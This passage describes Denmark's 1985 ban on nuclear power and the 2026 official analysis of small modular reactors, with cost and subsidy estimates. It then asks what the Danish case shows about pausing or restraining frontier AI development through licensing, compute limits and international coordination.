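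Some news reports wrongly described the government's plan to investigate nuclear power as a repeal of the ban. Lars Aagaard, the climate and energy minister from the centrist Moderates, argued that Denmark could not lift the ban before studying the risks and the potential (Danish Offshore Industry, *The government will investigate the potential of nuclear power*, 2025). Switzerland went further in June 2026, when its parliament voted to lift its ban on new plants, although Blackburn expects opponents to force a popular vote (*Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*, 2026).

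The government published its terms of reference in January 2026, as *Kommissorium for analyse af nye atomkraftteknologier* (2026). They divide the work into three tracks:

- how small modular reactors would fit into the energy system, and at what cost
- what laws, authorities and skills Denmark would need, including for safety and waste
- whether Danish firms want to supply parts for such reactors or buy their power and heat

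A small modular reactor (SMR) is a reactor of up to about 300 megawatts, designed for series production in a factory. Some designs called SMRs are larger.

The analysis leaves out land-use planning, environmental rules for future sites and the treatment of neighbours. Postponing these subjects is odd, given that nine in ten people near one proposed Danish site once signed against it. Under its terms, the analysis will not by itself start any new initiative, and it is due to be completed in the second quarter of 2026.

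As a consequence of the 1985 resolution, the Electricity Supply Act now prohibits nuclear plants for electricity production. Lifting the ban would therefore require amending the Act, not only passing a new resolution.

Industry was already preparing. Nuclear Engineering International's *Denmark launches SMR study* mentions a coalition of Danish business organisations, universities and companies in December 2025. The Technical University of Denmark opened a nuclear energy centre in 2024. Two Danish companies, Copenhagen Atomics and Saltfoss, are developing reactors that use molten salt as a coolant, although the ban leaves them without a home market.

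### What small reactors would cost

The Danish Energy Agency commissioned the technical and economic work from Ea Energy Analyses, a Danish consultancy, and VTT, a Finnish research centre. They screened 85 Western reactor designs and judged four advanced enough for series production by 2040. Their main benchmark was the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor under construction at Darlington in Canada.

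The first Darlington unit costs 90 million kroner per megawatt, and the budget for the fourth is 56 million. Ea Energianalyse and VTT's *Analyse af SMR-teknologiers indpasning og effekter i det danske energisystem* (2026), the main report, starts from the fourth unit's budget and raises it to 68 million for Denmark, because Denmark would probably build only one or two reactors at each site. It then assumes a learning rate of 10 per cent, so costs fall by a tenth each time total capacity doubles. If Western countries build the equivalent of 100 such reactors over 25 years, the Danish cost falls to 60 million in 2040 and 54 million in 2050.

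The analysts estimated the value of Danish reactors using Balmorel, a computer model that calculates the cheapest way to build and run the European energy system. They ran it with no Danish reactors, with 600 megawatts and with 1,500 megawatts, and compared the cost of the rest of the system in each case. The reactors' value is the amount by which they reduce that cost, and building them pays if this is more than they cost.

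| Reactors opening in 2040, central estimate | Electricity only | Electricity and district heating |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost, million kroner per megawatt | 60 | 60, plus a heat connection |
| Cost at which building pays | about 40 | about 60 |
| Cost of the electricity, kroner per megawatt-hour | 754 | 552 |
| Capacity in the subsidy estimate | 900 megawatts | 600 megawatts |
| Likely subsidy over 40 years | 65 billion kroner | 10 billion kroner |
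| Amount the state would need to reserve | about 90 billion kroner | just under 25 billion kroner |

The economic case for a reactor depends on whether it also supplies heat. A reactor that only generates electricity would have to compete with wind and solar at expected average prices below 500 kroner per megawatt-hour. One that also heats homes roughly breaks even in 2040 and lowers total costs by 2050. In the model, the heating reactors are in Copenhagen and Aarhus because the large heat networks are there, but public consent might be hardest to win in those cities.

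The state has put 2.8 gigawatts of offshore wind out to tender, with a subsidy ceiling of 44 billion kroner. These wind farms would produce about as much electricity as 1,500 megawatts of reactors, which would need reserves of roughly 115 billion kroner. The gap is smaller than it looks because the wind guarantee runs for 20 years and the nuclear guarantee for 40, but the state would carry the nuclear risk for twice as long.

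These numbers are uncertain. Ikonen and colleagues think it is probably 10 to 15 years too early for trustworthy cost projections, because no Western SMR is in commercial operation. The central estimate is based on the budget for a fourth reactor at a site where the first is unfinished, and on a construction time of four years. Recent large Western projects ran late partly because builders started before the detailed designs were complete, and SMR makers have yet to show that they can avoid this. The calculation also omits the cost of dismantling the plants and training regulators.

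Other assumptions favour nuclear power. Ea Energy Analyses and VTT's *Effects and value of SMR technologies in the Danish energy system* (2026) includes scenarios that take Denmark's future mix of power plants from official projections instead of calculating the cheapest mix. This makes the system without reactors more expensive, so adding reactors saves more. In one of these scenarios, even electricity-only reactors are worth their cost by 2050. The case against them is fairly strong for 2040 but much weaker for 2050.

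New reactors would now have little climate benefit because, in the model, they mainly displace offshore wind and solar. With 1,500 megawatts of nuclear capacity, Denmark burns only about 1 petajoule less gas in 2050, equivalent to some 60,000 tonnes of CO2 if it is natural gas. The single reactor in the earlier calculation would have saved nearly a hundred times as much CO2 each year while coal dominated. The new reactors would also save about 10 petajoules of biomass, which could matter if Denmark stops importing wood. Import dependence gets slightly worse by one measure. Denmark needs imports in a few more hours of the year because the reactors replace both backup gas plants and wind farms.

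Timing is the other obstacle. According to the main report, it is unlikely that Denmark could have commercial, series-built reactors before 2040. VedvarendeEnergi (2026), a group that campaigns for renewable energy, argues that choosing nuclear power would delay fossil-free electricity from 2030–32 to about 2045. This assumes that Denmark would stop building wind and solar while it waits for reactors, which the Folketing ruled out in its statement of May 2025. The objection would be fair against a proposal to build reactors instead of wind farms.

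### The government of June 2026

A general election in March 2026 interrupted the review. On 1 June Mette Frederiksen announced a coalition of the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Social Liberals and the Moderates. The first three voted in 1985 to exclude nuclear power. The Moderates, whose minister ordered the analysis, did not yet exist.

The coalition's programme commits Denmark to more offshore wind in the North Sea and the Baltic, according to Riviera's *New Danish government commits to aggressive expansion of offshore wind* (2026). In September the new climate and energy minister, the Social Liberal Samira Nawa, dropped a 2018 limit on the number of onshore turbines. "Our goal is more green energy, not less," Nawa said, in Jyllands-Posten's *Klimaminister fjerner loft for antal vindmøller på land* (2026) ("Climate minister removes cap on number of onshore wind turbines").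 Supporters of SMRs mostly present them as a supplement to wind, so neither step settles whether Denmark should allow nuclear power. The ban was apparently still in place in early December 2026, and an early repeal seems unlikely because the parties that imposed it are back in office and the official cost estimates give them little reason to hurry.

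## What the Danish case can show about restraining AI

### Denmark in the surveys of forgone technologies

Writers on AI policy collect cases of forgone technologies to test the common belief that someone will always build a technology if it is useful enough. Denmark hardly appears in their surveys, though it looks like an obvious case. Maas's *Paths Untaken*, published by the legal forum Verfassungsblog, covers a planned Soviet internet, nuclear-powered aircraft and dozens of abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, but neither Denmark nor civil nuclear power. The essay grew out of a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, which Maas rated subjectively for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across most tasks.

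The research group AI Impacts has discussed civil nuclear power but says little about Denmark. Its case study by Jeffrey Heninger, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), names Denmark once, in a list of countries where nuclear power is illegal, and examines France, the United States, Germany and Italy. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from Heninger's cases and mentions Italy's ban but not Denmark's. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists nuclear energy among valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, but names no country. Charlie Harrison's essay on protest movements, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, relies mainly on Germany and states that Italy never introduced nuclear power, although Heninger reports that Italy had shut down four plants by 1990.

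Academic work has the same gap. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early atomic age, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules, but Hatz has no category for a country's refusal of civil nuclear power. Historians of energy have paid Denmark more attention. Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* compares it with Austria, West Germany, Italy and Sweden.

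Denmark rejected nuclear power before it had any nuclear power stations and a year before Chernobyl, whereas Germany and Italy, the usual examples of restraint, closed working reactors after accidents abroad. A reader of Harrison's essay objected that most of its cases involve technologies already in use, while restraint over AGI might have to come before anyone uses it. That objection applies less to Denmark than to Germany.

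### The argument from Denmark

None of these surveys makes a full argument from Denmark to AI, but one could run as follows:

1. Nuclear power offered Denmark real gains.
2. Denmark declined it largely because of perceived risk.
3. The decision lasted for decades.
4. A democracy can therefore forgo a valuable technology.
5. AI is similar enough to nuclear power for this to matter.

Denmark gave up real benefits by rejecting nuclear power. Heninger uses estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power kills 0.03. At those rates, a single reactor producing 6.3 terawatt-hours a year in place of coal would have prevented nearly 160 deaths annually. Some of those people would have lived in neighbouring countries, and the coal rate may be too high for power stations with good filters. The reactor would also have avoided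 5.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, worth about 290 million dollars at the 51 dollars a tonne that Heninger takes from the US government.

It is less clear that anyone was strongly tempted by nuclear power. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt the AI Impacts cases, because much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, which no company can sell. The doubt is especially strong for Denmark, where power companies belonged mostly to municipalities and consumer co-operatives, so cheaper electricity would have benefited customers rather than investors. Elsam wanted a secure supply of fuel, but nobody stood to make a large profit.

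AI companies expect to make fortunes, and the possible gains from AI are far larger than those from a Danish reactor. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the odds at about even that AI will automate most work this century and push world economic growth above 30 per cent a year. The climate benefit of a Danish reactor was a fraction of one per cent of national income. Grace's partial answer is that an AI system likely to destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, however much they expect to earn. But this removes the temptation only for people who believe the danger is real.

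Perceived risk explains Denmark's postponement of nuclear power in 1976 better than it explains the final refusal in 1985. By then the utilities were burning coal, and a critic could say that Denmark was dropping a project it no longer needed. Maas finds similarly mixed motives in other cases, including infighting and diplomatic haggling, with genuine concern about risk decisive in only a few.

Denmark's 1976 postponement resembles the global halt on frontier AI (the most capable general systems) that Barnett and Scher propose in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The halt would last until researchers could justify confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk. Denmark's condition for ending its postponement was a solution for nuclear waste, yet the Folketing excluded nuclear power a year after the environment agency had judged that a waste store in a suitable salt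 dome was technically feasible. An AI company could reasonably conclude that meeting the condition for ending a halt would not guarantee permission to resume. Governments could reduce that worry by agreeing in advance who would judge whether the condition had been met.

Protest also mattered more in Denmark than in some of the better-known cases. Harrison measures the influence of protests as the probability of an outcome with them minus the probability without them, and puts it at 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's nuclear phase-out. Harrison's estimates are rough guesses made after a few hours' research on each case. Without protests, Elsam would probably have received a licence in the mid-1970s, so a figure above 30 points seems reasonable for the first Danish delay.

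The decision has lasted 41 years, through governments of the left and the right. In a later AI Impacts essay, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger notes that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. Denmark fits that pattern, but its restraint was easy to maintain. Coal, gas, imports and later wind supplied enough electricity that no government had to defend excluding nuclear power during a serious shortage.

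Enforcement was easy too. The 1985 resolution did not make it an offence to build a reactor, yet no utility tried. Maas describes a more extreme case in England, where investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Even a weak or imaginary prohibition can deter people who need a great deal of capital and the goodwill of the state, as the developers of today's largest AI projects do.

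Training advanced AI may not always take as much computation as it does now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 41 in five years. Nuclear power stations did not shrink comparably while the Folketing was waiting. Heninger expects progress in algorithms to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and researchers move to other fields. That is plausible, but even a 1.5-fold fall each year would cut the number of chips needed by almost nine-tenths in five years.

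The Danish case is easiest to overstate as evidence about democracies in general. Heninger concludes that political decisions can determine whether people use a technology, and that technological development is not inevitable. Denmark's decision supports the first conclusion but provides almost no evidence about the second, because development continued abroad. Other democracies also chose differently. France launched its large nuclear programme after the same oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. A Danish minister could have licensed a plant in much the same way until the Folketing removed that power in 1974.

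Some writers use nuclear history to argue against restraint. *The axis of US decline*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, groups opposition to nuclear power with opposition to AI and data centres, and treats decline as a choice. It considers what would have happened if the United States had built the thousand nuclear plants its planners wanted by 2000. Denmark is a poor example of national decline, since it remained one of the richest countries in the world. But its decision did lead to two decades of dirtier air and higher emissions, and an honest case for restraint has to include those harms.

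### Is AI similar enough?

Critics of nuclear analogies point out that AI is a general-purpose technology and that software is hard to detect and easy to copy. Private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful even if the match is not close, because it can supply concepts, lead people to consider more policies and show what would not work. This defence suits the Danish case well if the aim is to identify which of Denmark's advantages AI policy lacks.

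Maas names three features that seem to have helped states or companies hold back on their own: long projects with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge of the technology, and public aversion. The table lists four more that mattered in Denmark.

| Condition | Nuclear power in Denmark, 1974–85 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| No profit until a long project is complete | Yes | No, each new model can earn money |
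| One institutional owner | Nearly | No, rival companies in rival states |
| Public aversion | Strong by 1978 | Growing |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas and imports | Existing and narrower AI systems |
| Visible sites | Yes | Data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| One licensing decision | Yes | No |
| Harm across borders | Possible | Possibly global, from one system |

A reactor earns nothing during years of construction, so Elsam lost little when the government postponed its licence. AI developers sell one model while they train the next, and a pause would hit companies that already have customers, employees and investors. Unlike AI development, reactor planning in western Denmark also belonged to a single organisation, Elsam, which the Folketing could stop with one decision.

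Public aversion has probably changed most since Maas wrote in 2022. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* criticises efforts to pause or ban data centre construction as blunt and reactive. These efforts show that some opposition to AI now has a local target, as opposition to Danish reactors did at Gyllingnæs and Søra. Heninger found that American campaigners against nuclear power also began with single sites, including Bodega Bay in California, before they built national organisations. But if one data centre is blocked, the developer can train its model somewhere else.

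Denmark gave up much less by rejecting nuclear power because it had substitutes. Harrison makes a similar point about CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. The chemical company DuPont came to support an international agreement to cut them partly because it could sell the replacements. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier AI models. However, a state could restrict the training of new models and let people keep using the existing ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would do this by limiting the computation used in training. Users would then give up only future improvements.

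The same regime would put large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. This would make AI more like nuclear power, where an inspector can see a reactor under construction years before it starts. But as Korzekwa notes, a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Monitors would need to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

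Denmark's licensing law also required Elsam to get permission before it built anything. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for a comparable rule for AI. Developers would have to submit safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power, and work would be illegal until a neutral third party certified it. A single licence ensures that a decision against the technology takes effect, but France's rapid programme suggests that it does not by itself make caution more likely.

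The most serious difference between nuclear power and AI is the scale of the possible harm. Two nuclear plants pose roughly twice the risk of one, so each plant a country rejects removes some danger. Korzekwa warns that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those for nuclear power would still not be enough. Danes faced a milder version of this problem with Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant near Copenhagen that put them at risk even though Denmark had rejected nuclear power.

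### Countries that use AI and countries that build it

The 1985 resolution kept nuclear power stations out of Denmark while other countries kept building and improving them. Development elsewhere made Danish restraint easier, and it limits what the case can show about AI more than any other feature. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that can learn about a new technology by using it, which is risky if the consequences are irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping if the technology proves harmful. Denmark could wait and still learn from reactors in Sweden, Germany and the United States. A worldwide halt on frontier AI would leave no country ahead to learn from, although researchers could still study existing systems.

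The same paper calls the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. That is a fair point about the systems of the past three years, but it is weaker evidence about future systems that could do far more, and a single disaster would far outweigh several safe years.

Denmark is still mainly a user of AI. Barnett and Scher name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that aim to build systems better than people at most cognitive tasks. All three are American or American-owned, and Denmark has no comparable developer. It does have decisions to make about computing. In June 2026 the University of Copenhagen (2026) publicised a brief by researchers at CAISA, a Danish research centre on AI and society, about hosting an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing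 centre of the kind the European Commission wants built. The researchers asked for a democratic debate about its purpose and who would have access to it.

If Denmark refused to let companies train frontier AI models on its territory, the decision would resemble the one it made in 1985. The country would avoid the local burdens and lose some investment and influence, while companies trained the models elsewhere. A small country has more power if it controls something that developers everywhere need. The Netherlands is in this position because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

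The United States could slow frontier AI far more than Denmark could, but it would also give up more. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. For each country, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does, so it has a reason to race when the rival is racing. But if both go slowly, the chance falls to 10 per cent, so racing against a cautious rival adds 40 percentage points of risk. Each country may therefore prefer to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

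A Swedish reactor did not threaten to give Sweden power over Denmark, nor did it make a Danish reactor safer or more urgent. The Folketing could therefore consider only the benefits and drawbacks for Denmark. Its decision is little evidence that the United States or China would stop developing AI while the other continued.

Governments might still overestimate what they would lose by restraining AI. One reader of the LessWrong copy of Heninger's essay objected that many states already treat leadership in AI as a national strategy. Heninger thinks politicians cannot know whether the promised gains will arrive in time to matter to them. Forecasts for nuclear power were too high. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about 20 per cent. Regulation was one reason for the shortfall, so the missed forecast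 does not show that the technology itself was disappointing.

### Preventing innovation and preventing spread

Heninger argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of an existing technology. Innovation usually depends on a few places with unusual concentrations of skill and money, and if regulation stifles one of them, the work often does not move elsewhere. Copying is simpler because the design already exists and its benefits are obvious.

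The main evidence is American nuclear power. Between 1978 and 2013, American companies began building no reactors that they later finished. Heninger attributes this largely to safety regulation making new plants too expensive. Countries that kept building still use designs from before 1970. China's small experimental molten-salt reactor, for instance, follows one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. This supports the claim but does not prove it, since engineers may keep old designs because they work and new ones are expensive to test.

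The success of the Danish resolution doesn't show that controls on the spread of AI would work. Denmark only had to stop itself from buying nuclear plants, while such controls would have to stop others from getting something they want. Britain tried to do this during much of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when it restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of textile machines. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and left for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Britain lifted its last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

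The resolution also did little to prevent innovation. Denmark had already given up its own reactor design in 1963 for commercial reasons, and two Danish companies are now developing molten-salt reactors despite having no home market. Korzekwa argues that limits on deployment slow development because builders get less practice and costs stay high. That may be true worldwide, but one small country's refusal was not enough to have this effect.

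For AI, both kinds of control have problems. Frontier development is concentrated in a few companies that depend on a few chip suppliers, which makes it a promising target by Heninger's reasoning, but those companies are in the countries with the strongest reasons to continue. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold back AI-driven growth for long, because it would need lasting global coordination while the cost of training kept falling. Spread is even harder to control, since someone with a copy of a model can send it abroad in minutes, whereas Slater had to cross the Atlantic and rebuild the machines by hand. Governments have a better chance of stopping the training of a more capable model than of recalling one that people have already downloaded, so each model that developers release for download reduces what a halt can prevent.
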